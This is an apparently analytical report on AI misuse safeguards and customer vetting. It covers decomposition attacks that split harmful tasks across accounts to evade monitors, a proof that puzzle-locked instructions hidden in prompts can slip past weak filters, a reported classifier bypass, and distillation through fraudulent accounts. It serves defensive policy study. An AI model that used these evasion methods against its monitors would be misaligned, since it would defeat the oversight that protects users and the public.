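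Splitting a harmful task across messages or sessions does not work against every model. *Magnet* (2026) compared harmful tasks sent in one message, over several messages and across separate sessions. Splitting raised the success rate on many models but made no meaningful difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. It is also unclear how often people try it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes searching past requests for a shared goal rather than similar wording, notes that measuring this would require private usage logs that its researchers did not have.

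*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what even an ideal monitor could achieve. This monitor stores every request and can determine exactly what each answer would provide, but it can't tell which accounts share answers with each other. If three accounts each ask for a different piece of an attack, they might belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The monitor must treat both cases the same way if the provider's records are identical.

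The monitor can still stop the attack by blocking one essential piece, but it will also block innocent people who want that piece. The best strategy is to block, for each harmful task, the piece that the fewest innocent people request. If stopping every task requires refusing D harmless requests, and the monitor may refuse at most B, the attacker's success rate on the least protected task is at least 1 − B/D.

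Sun and colleagues assembled 91 cyber tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work that make up those tasks. To stop every attack, a provider would have to refuse 1,998 of the harmless requests, or 17.5%. A provider willing to refuse only 1% of them could reduce the attacker's success rate to about 94%. All ten monitoring policies they tested either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests.

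These figures assume that the attacker's requests, and the accounts that send them, look just like innocent ones. A monitor can do much better if innocent requests come from recognisable, established accounts and the attacker's come from new ones, but it loses this advantage if the attacker can keep retrying. The 17.5% also applies only to requests for the same pieces, which are probably a small part of all traffic. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as a reliable way to link identities or a cost for creating new ones.

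### What the impossibility proof shows

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limit, which comes from computing power. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long, predictable amount of computation to open. A standard version requires calculating r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square r, then square the result, repeating this t times in total, and extra computers don't help.

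In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The main model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter doesn't have time to solve it and so cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The result assumes that the puzzles are slow to solve, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter uses far less computation than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. The proof also uses a model specially built to find these puzzles and obey them, so it shows that such a model can exist, not that Claude or GPT is one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that security flaws that once looked contrived have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million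 from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

They also prove a result about filters that check a model's answers. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but it requires a specially built model and a specially defined kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly.

The proof is a good reason to distrust a small, low-compute filter around a model whose operator doesn't understand it. It applies less well to a provider that trained the model and can inspect it. Anthropic's probe, for instance, reads the model's activations, so it falls outside the main theorem. The proof also adds little to the dual-use argument, because a filter with enough computing power could find the hidden instruction, while a vaccine researcher's question may contain nothing hidden.

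### Judging requests on several dimensions

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, think providers can make much better decisions from the content of requests than they do now. They object to banning whole topics, which blocks defenders, and to relying on stated intent, which attackers can fake. Instead, they rate each request on five dimensions. The table shows their experts' ratings of the request to collect credentials and delete logs.

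| Dimension | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Low |

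A provider can turn these ratings into rules. One strict policy would allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, though Linder and colleagues say this would block many legitimate requests. Since the ratings don't depend on stated intent, both versions of the credentials request should get the same decision.

The dimensions can also separate requests that a topic ban would treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to make software run automatically, one when a user logs in to Windows and the other when a Cisco network device starts up. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category. But Windows administrators often need to make software run at login, while the Cisco request is rarer, requires more expertise and carries more risk, so a provider could reasonably answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

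This partly answers the dual-use argument, because a provider can set a sensible policy without knowing each sender's purpose. It can ask whether answering a given text does more good than harm across everyone who sends it. In simplified form, it should answer when q × harm is less than (1 − q) × benefit. Suppose again that q is 1 in 10,000. If a malicious user would do 1,000 times as much harm as an honest user would do good, the expected harm is about a tenth of the expected benefit, and the provider should answer. If a malicious user would do a million times as much, the expected harm is about 100 times the expected benefit, and the provider should refuse.

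This reasoning should work fairly well for much of cybersecurity, where there are many defenders and many requests carry limited risk. It works badly for the most dangerous parts of biology, where the possible harm is so large that even a tiny q can justify a refusal. Refusing may then be the right policy on average, even though it leaves the vaccine researcher without an answer.

The evidence for the framework consists of expert judgements and worked examples, and includes no measured error rates for a deployed system. Experts sometimes disagreed on the ratings, and Linder and colleagues have not automated the rating process. They call their approach "necessary but not sufficient" because it rates each request in isolation and can miss a project split across several requests.

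Linder and colleagues suggest trusted access for verified professionals when the content of a request cannot reveal its purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for biology, in which a model could answer a question about viral surface proteins once the user had shown a biosafety certificate.

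## Checking who the customer is

A biosafety certificate helps an AI provider only if it is genuine, still valid and belongs to the person using the model. Banks have checked claims like these for decades, and AI companies openly borrow their methods. OpenAI listed "strong KYC [know-your-customer] and identity verification" among its criteria for access to more powerful cyber tools in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

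### What each bank check establishes

Suppose a company that says it imports laboratory equipment wants to open a bank account. To identify the customer, the bank first asks for the company's legal name, address and registration number, and for the name, address, date of birth and ID number of any individual it has to identify. The bank has not yet checked any of these details.

Verification compares those claims with something the applicant did not write, such as a passport or a company register. If a live photo matches the passport, the bank can be fairly confident that it is dealing with the passport's owner, though forged and borrowed identities sometimes get through. A register entry shows that the company exists, but the company may still do no business, and the person at the counter may be acting for somebody else.

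The bank therefore looks for the beneficial owner. US rules that took effect in 2018 require a company to name everyone who owns at least 25% of it, plus one person who runs it. The bank checks these people's identities, but it can generally take the company's word that they are the owners unless it has a reason for doubt. A person with a real passport may be standing in for someone else, and a shell company makes this easier.

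The bank also asks what the account is for. The importer might say that it will pay three German suppliers and receive about $200,000 a month from universities. The bank can't tell on the first day whether this is true, but it can compare the answer with later payments. If $2 million arrives from a casino, the bank has a reason to ask questions. A customer who plans ahead can avoid such questions by describing the payments they intend to make and lying only about the reason for them.

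The bank then gives the customer a risk rating, which typically depends on the customer's country, line of business and ownership, and on the services it wants. A high rating means that customers of this kind cause trouble more often than others. Most of them are still honest, so the rating mainly helps the bank decide where to focus its effort.

Banks run enhanced checks on high-risk customers, such as foreign politicians and senior officials. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires these checks. The bank has to find out where the person's wealth came from, get a senior manager's approval and watch the account more closely. Tax returns or a house sale contract can show that the wealth has a lawful origin, but they are very little help in predicting what the customer will do next.

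Finally, the bank updates its file on the customer. Many banks review high-risk customers about once a year and low-risk ones every few years, and also when something important changes. The file can go out of date between reviews. For example, the importer's owners might sell the company a week after the bank approves it, and the bank might not find out for years.

After these checks, the bank knows whom to hold responsible and what the customer claims to be doing, but not what the customer intends. AI companies have a harder version of this problem. The crime behind laundered money has usually already happened and may have left records, while a provider deciding whether to help with a virus or a software exploit has to judge how its help might be used later. Terrorist financing is a closer comparison, because legally obtained money can fund a future attack.

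Identity is still worth checking. A provider that knows who its customers are can turn away people it has already banned, connect accounts that belong to the same person and tell the police whom to look for. Identity checks should deter attackers who fear being traced, but should matter much less to those whose own government would protect them.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme for security professionals in February 2026. The pilot offered individuals an automated identity check and invited some teams to apply for more permissive models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

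In April OpenAI announced that it planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but these figures don't show how many have enrolled. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests, to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them.

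OpenAI said it didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria that software could increasingly apply without manual decisions. This is fair to a small security team unknown to OpenAI. But software can check a customer's identity much more easily than their purpose, so the more a company automates its vetting, the more the result is likely to depend on identity alone.

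The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's or employer's systems, which security teams use to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they need a separate approval with stronger verification. The most capable specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

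The tiers differ greatly for offensive work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%.

Blue and Red relax different safeguards. On GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue lifted the system-level blocks but left the model's trained refusals in place. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less. If OpenAI approves the wrong person for Blue, that person gains almost nothing on the requests in this test. If it approves the wrong organisation for Red, the organisation gains nearly everything, so it makes sense to vet Red applicants more strictly. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive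 work, which is the tier's purpose.

OpenAI is also cautious about giving Blue users its newest models. It says GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users.

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the applicant undergoes a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and a review of other signals, such as the condition of the device. The company Persona carries out the verification. The applicant must also register a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret and is very hard to copy. Enrolling turns off passwords and text-message codes, so a thief can't get in by tricking the user into revealing a password.

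OpenAI originally required individual members to have a key by 1 September 2026. Its help pages now list 1 October as the deadline for existing users, so OpenAI seems to have given them an extra month.

The ID check connects a real person to the account, and the key makes it likely that the same person is logging in six months later. Banks need similar assurance because criminals sometimes take over an honest customer's account. But the key does not stop its owner from lending it to someone else or show what the owner plans to do.

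The programme also has a version of the bank's refresh. Members who turn off the extra account security or no longer have a suitable key can lose their approval, and they then have to verify their identity again. This checks whether the account is still secure, but not whether the member still works in security.

Verification can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and apologised. It asked those users to reapply but didn't guarantee approval. OpenAI didn't say how many people lost access or whether the fault had let in anyone it should have rejected.

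Organisations have to describe their security work and say which OpenAI workspace they will use. OpenAI says that a commercial contract alone doesn't guarantee access. Organisations can't pass their access on to their own customers, which is how OpenAI addresses the problem of the hidden beneficial owner.

Many organisations would rather hire a security firm than run these models themselves, so OpenAI makes an exception for approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. A partner can use the models on a customer's behalf, but the customer doesn't get direct access (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). OpenAI then depends on the partner to know who the customers are. Similarly, in correspondent banking, one bank handles payments for another bank's customers without having vetted each of them, which is why regulators treat it as high-risk.

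### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic asks for more evidence of what an applicant does for a living. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Before that, everyone it approved got the same access.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
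| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

Defense Access mainly requires an identity check, a description of the work and a statement that certain security controls are in place. Anthropic also uses Persona for its identity checks. It accepts physical passports, national identity cards and driver's licences, but not scans, photocopies or digital IDs. Anthropic says the check usually takes less than five minutes and most failures come from problems such as a blurry photo. Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

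OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to verify customers, but they don't appear to share a blacklist. Anthropic says the verification data stays between the user, Persona and itself, unless the law requires it to hand the data over. This protects honest users' privacy, but it also means that someone Anthropic has banned can probably use the same passport to verify with OpenAI without OpenAI learning of the ban.

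A security testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation, membership of an international association of incident response teams or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide public information about its services. It also has to show a recent work document, such as a test report or client reference, with confidential details removed. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.

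Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This goes further than a bank's usual question about the purpose of an account, because applicants have to show past work, not just describe their plans. A year of genuine work is hard to fake. It shows that the applicant is a competent security tester, but a competent tester who wanted to commit a crime would have the same record.

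Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks because applicants attest to their own security controls. For a red team, these include background checks on staff and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce a few controls itself, such as making login keys for software expire after seven days, but it is less able to see how thoroughly a customer has checked its employees.

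Specialized Access has the strictest review. Anthropic examines each applicant in depth together with the US government. The applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what work it can't do in the tier below. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, since most operators only need defensive help.

Anthropic's equivalent of a risk rating is a list of reasons it might turn an organisation down, published in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page. Anthropic considers the organisation's main business, the laws where the organisation operates, and whether Anthropic can confirm who the organisation is. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may be more likely to pass the capabilities on.

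It also considers the risk that someone could compel a customer to give up its access. Checking only for dishonesty would miss this risk, because even a completely honest security firm may have to obey an order from its government. But the criterion means that some firms will have trouble getting approved because of where they are, whatever their conduct.

The other safeguards still apply after approval. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay in place. Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although customers who already have an exemption can keep zero data retention. OpenAI similarly warned in April that access to its permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. Both companies seem to accept that they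 need to monitor what customers do after sign-up as well as check them at sign-up.

A member that wants to use the programme for its own clients needs a separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts services in which the member's staff run the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report or a patched program. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts, because it hasn't vetted those clients.

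The best enrolment figures are for Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first gave selected organisations its Mythos models for cyberdefence. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that the programme began with about 50 participants and then added 150 from more than fifteen countries, in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access, and they don't need new approval for current models.

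### Vetting biologists

The programmes for biology are newer and have fewer published rules. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and said in August 2026 that it had enrolled the first participants. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the version with relaxed safeguards. By November, life scientists could apply for access to its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. None of these announcements gives enrolment figures.

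OpenAI restricts its life science program to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it. A graduate student therefore can't qualify individually by showing a passport, though a cybersecurity student might qualify for Daybreak Blue that way. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* says that the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but some requests are still blocked.

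Asking about biosafety controls makes sense because an institution with honest staff can still let a dangerous sample escape or a stranger use its account. It also moves much of the vetting to the institution, since OpenAI knows the university and its safety procedures but relies on the university to know its researchers.

*Know Your Scientist*, a proposal by Feldman and colleagues for AI tools that design proteins, centres on this arrangement. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. Software would then compare the scientists' designs with known dangerous sequences, and the provider would look for behaviour that doesn't fit their declared research. Feldman and colleagues argue that providers could start now, because the institutions already exist and the scheme needs no new law.

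In their example, two users generate sequences resembling influenza proteins. An institution could confirm that the first user works in a vaccine laboratory, and could tell the provider that the second studies mitochondria and has no approved project on influenza. The provider would struggle to learn either fact from a passport or from the sequences.

How much an institution's endorsement is worth depends on what the institution checks. A personnel office can confirm that somebody works there without knowing anything about their experiments. A biosafety committee, which reviews plans for risky research, would know much more. Institutions also need a reason to be careful. A university that loses nothing when it vouches for the wrong person will be tempted to approve everyone on its payroll, but one that could lose access for all its scientists may refuse to vouch for anyone whose work looks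 unusual.

Anthropic already uses a light form of vouching when it offers discounted subscriptions to scientists. It verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. That seems reasonable when the benefit is a cheaper subscription to models with ordinary safeguards. It would be much riskier for a model that answers questions about virology, because the company would be relying on one busy professor to notice a problem with a new member of the group.

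Vouching also leaves out scientists who don't belong to a recognised institution, and it fails if the institution itself is the threat. An institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, could have truthfully confirmed that an applicant was a trained microbiologist on its staff. Interviewing the applicant wouldn't have helped much either, because they might have believed the work was defensive.

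The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a framework for managed access to biological AI tools. Developers would match their checks to the danger of each tool, leaving harmless tools open to everyone and limiting more dangerous ones to users with a legitimate need. Most biologists would then avoid a long application. The framework depends on developers being able to tell which tools are dangerous, which is hard for a new tool whose uses nobody has explored. It can also do little about tools that people have already downloaded, because the developer no longer controls access to them.

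### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two models by nationality, which Anthropic's account checks couldn't establish. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report on bypassing Fable's safeguards, the government applied export controls to both models, requiring Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States.

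The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

The order covered a French engineer in Seattle but not an American in Paris, so a user's location wouldn't have shown whether it applied to them. Routine ID checks would have helped only partly, because Anthropic accepts driver's licences and a US licence generally doesn't state the holder's nationality. Business accounts were harder still, because Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every person using Claude through them. A company might have hundreds of employees on one account, or build Claude into a product for its own customers.

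Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Its solution was the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique almost every time. In the other cases, the model may still give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

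The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks to it quickly.

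The order was badly matched to the fault that prompted it. The bypass relied on the wording of a prompt, so an American could have used it as easily as a foreigner. Keeping foreign nationals out might have reduced the number of hostile users, but it would not have fixed the weakness. Retraining the classifier dealt with the weakness for all users, without requiring Anthropic to know their nationality.

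On 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable. The small number of vetted Mythos users presumably made that decision easier. Anthropic had no comparable list of Fable's users, so it couldn't restore access for the Americans among them first.

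## Shell companies, resold accounts and false identities

Even if Anthropic had known the nationality of every Fable 5 account holder in June 2026, it would not have known who was using each account. A paid stand-in or a shell company can pass an identity check without revealing the real user, and someone who steals a customer's account may never face the check.

This also makes bans less effective. When a provider bans the named customer, the hidden user can carry on under another name, so the deterrent depends largely on how hard it is to get one. Researchers have measured this in finance.

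### An experiment in buying anonymous companies

A shell company usually costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. A company-formation agent, a business that sets up and sells companies, can often deliver one within days. Most shell companies have a legal purpose, such as holding assets. Under international standards, the authorities must be able to trace each one to its beneficial owner, so in practice the agent has to ask the buyer for identity documents.

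In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies really ask customers for proof of identity. Around 2011 they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. In most of the emails, they also asked what identity documents the agent would need.

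The researchers assigned versions of the email at random to see what made agents more careful. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions reminded the agent of the international rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

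In 48% of all replies, the agent was willing to sell a company without a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 22%, the agent asked for no ID at all. One agent in St Kitts asked for certified copies of an ID and two utility bills, plus two reference letters, while one American agent needed only a name for the new company.

The table gives results for the international sample, which included only a few US agents. The percentages are shares of all emails sent.

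| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Agent asked for certified ID | Agent asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Reminder of the rule | 391 | 48.6% | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| Penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Agents were about as willing to sell an untraceable company to the customer who looked corrupt as to the baseline customer. Fewer agents asked the corrupt-looking customer for certified documents, which Findley and his co-authors found especially worrying, but most of that drop came from agents who didn't reply. Among agents who replied, 33% asked the corrupt-looking customer for certified documents and 34% asked the baseline customer, so the agents seem to have been indifferent to the risk.

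The agents were more careful with the customer who looked like a terrorist financier, but 23 of the 425 emails still led to an offer that didn't require ID. One agent offered this customer anonymity for an extra $25.

The evidence that agents take bribes is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. Agents who were offered extra money were less likely to ask for certified documents. But they were also less likely to offer service without any ID, although this second change could be due to chance.

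About half of the international emails got no reply, and some of the silent agents may have been politely refusing a suspicious customer. To check, the researchers emailed those agents again under another name, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so most of the silence was unrelated to risk.

The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach to get an offer that required no ID. It equals one divided by the share of emails that bring such an offer. The count was 7.8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. In the separate US sample, 41.5% of the agents who replied required no ID.

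Most governments had believed the opposite about tax havens. The cost of enforcement can't explain the result, because poorer countries did better than rich ones. Findley and colleagues blame a lack of will in rich countries. They note that several places with regulated agents had near-perfect records, while the United States didn't license agents at all.

The researchers stopped before buying anything, so some agents who didn't ask for documents by email might have asked for them later. Even so, a customer who sent a dozen emails could expect at least one promising answer.

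### Ten years of new rules, and a test of banks

Findley, Gullo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 (*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022). Offers that required no ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but outright refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%. The second list of agents differed from the first, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but a large improvement would probably have been visible.

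The same team scored the rules of 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the worst had better rules on paper than most of the best had in 1990. Yet differences between jurisdictions' rules in 2010 accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how well their agents complied. The tax havens, which had come under heavy foreign pressure to reform, tended to do well on both rules and compliance.

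A shell company is much more useful to a money launderer once it has a bank account. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, therefore set up real shell companies and asked internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. ICIJ's report on the work, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), describes 12 companies in places with different reputations, including the Seychelles, Pakistan, Delaware and New Zealand. The researchers contacted about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries.

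The banks offered accounts to risky and harmless companies at nearly the same rate, and properly identified the owners about equally often. They did refuse more often, and more often failed to reply, when there were signs of terrorist financing. But about a third of the replies that requested documents didn't specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, so a stand-in's passport might have been enough.

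The banks were no keener on a company that expected $30 million a year in revenue than on one that expected $500,000, so greed doesn't explain this. Findley and colleagues suspect that banks mostly follow a routine. The experiment measured how banks responded to emails from strangers, and they might look harder before opening an account. Still, the risk ratings that are supposed to direct a bank's attention seem to have had little influence on these responses.

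### Registers of owners

If agents and banks don't reliably find the owner, a government can keep its own register of company owners. The early registers required owners to declare themselves, but nobody checked the entries, so the UK's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

The UK's company registrar, Companies House, has since made identity verification compulsory for directors and owners, starting on 18 November 2025, with a year for existing ones to comply. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of "people with significant control", roughly the UK's term for beneficial owners, had confirmed a verified identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their regular filing (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million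 appointments*). The first prosecutions ended in September with fines for three directors (Young, 2026, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*).

Those figures measure compliance, and the effect on crime is much harder to see. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) counts 815,280 new companies in the year to March 2026, up slightly from 801,871 the year before. The checks were compulsory for only roughly the last four months of that year, but they don't seem to have deterred many people. Companies House also acted against 157,679 companies, about 3% of the register, mostly using its own powers, such as removing information or striking a company off. It referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, and the High Court wound up five companies.

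Verification should at least get rid of invented people, though not of stand-ins who use their own names.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. The 2021 Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. It also announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Treasury argues that the change spares millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without harming national security. Foreign companies registered in the country must still report their foreign owners.

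Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that FinCEN effectively rewrote the law by exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion could deprive investigators of evidence. The exemption stands while the case continues, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026)). Banks still have to ask corporate customers who owns them, but they will have no complete federal record against which to check a domestic company's answer. This gap is notable because the country's agents were among the least likely to ask for ID.

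In 2024, the European Union adopted anti-money-laundering laws that require national registers to check the ownership information they receive. Most of the rules are due to apply from July 2027, so they have no track record yet.

### Relays and stolen keys

An AI account is easier to share than a company because several people can send requests through it at once. Reseller relays sell this shared access. Anthropic describes one account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the account's logins to infrastructure also used by a group of accounts it had already banned.

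Many kinds of customers use relays. A Chinese studio behind a network of more than 20 dating apps accessed Claude through relays. In two weeks of April 2026, it used Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people.

Attackers don't need a false identity if they can steal an API key, a secret code that lets software use an account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding a ransom, obtained AI keys belonging to one of their victims. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. Checking the account holder's identity could not have helped, because the account holder was a victim too. A seven-day limit on keys, like the one in Anthropic's red-team programme, would have restricted their use of the key to a week at most.

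### The distillation campaigns

The largest known use of false accounts has been distillation, training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to companies secretly distilling Claude, which it does not offer in China.

Someone can spread a model's dangerous capabilities by copying it, without ever asking it for help with a weapon. The copy does not keep the original model's safeguards. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model, which is trained on another model's conversations, can help with dangerous biology or cyber tasks even when those conversations contain little about either subject.

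Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic had reported on all three again, along with Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Exposing the companies and blocking their accounts had not stopped them. The table shows the campaigns for which Anthropic gave a total. Some of the account counts cover a shorter period than the exchange counts.

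| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

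Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but they rest largely on its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's report includes no reply from Moonshot, Zhipu or the others.

A ban can achieve little when the banned user has spare accounts, as Alibaba's campaign shows. After Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that all three companies used the same relays. Smaller operators can recover almost as fast. One relay that served virologists was running again within days of a ban.

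Moonshot also silently forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using its Kimi model sometimes got answers from Claude. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these users, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally.

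That user presumably did not know that Claude was involved. Anthropic received the request from a fraudulent account that probably appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Moonshot ran the account and used it to relay the user's question. Even if Anthropic had discovered that Moonshot ran the account, it would still not have identified the user.

The number of requests per account also affects how easily a provider can detect a campaign. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A person typing into a chat window would struggle to send that many, but a busy software company might do so. If Moonshot spread its forwarded requests evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. That looks like ordinary use, so a provider would have to notice what thousands of such accounts have in common.

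Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to the same relay, then tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole network. It also checks the requests themselves with classifiers trained to recognise distillation. When Anthropic suspects that an account is reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it.

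### What a new identity costs

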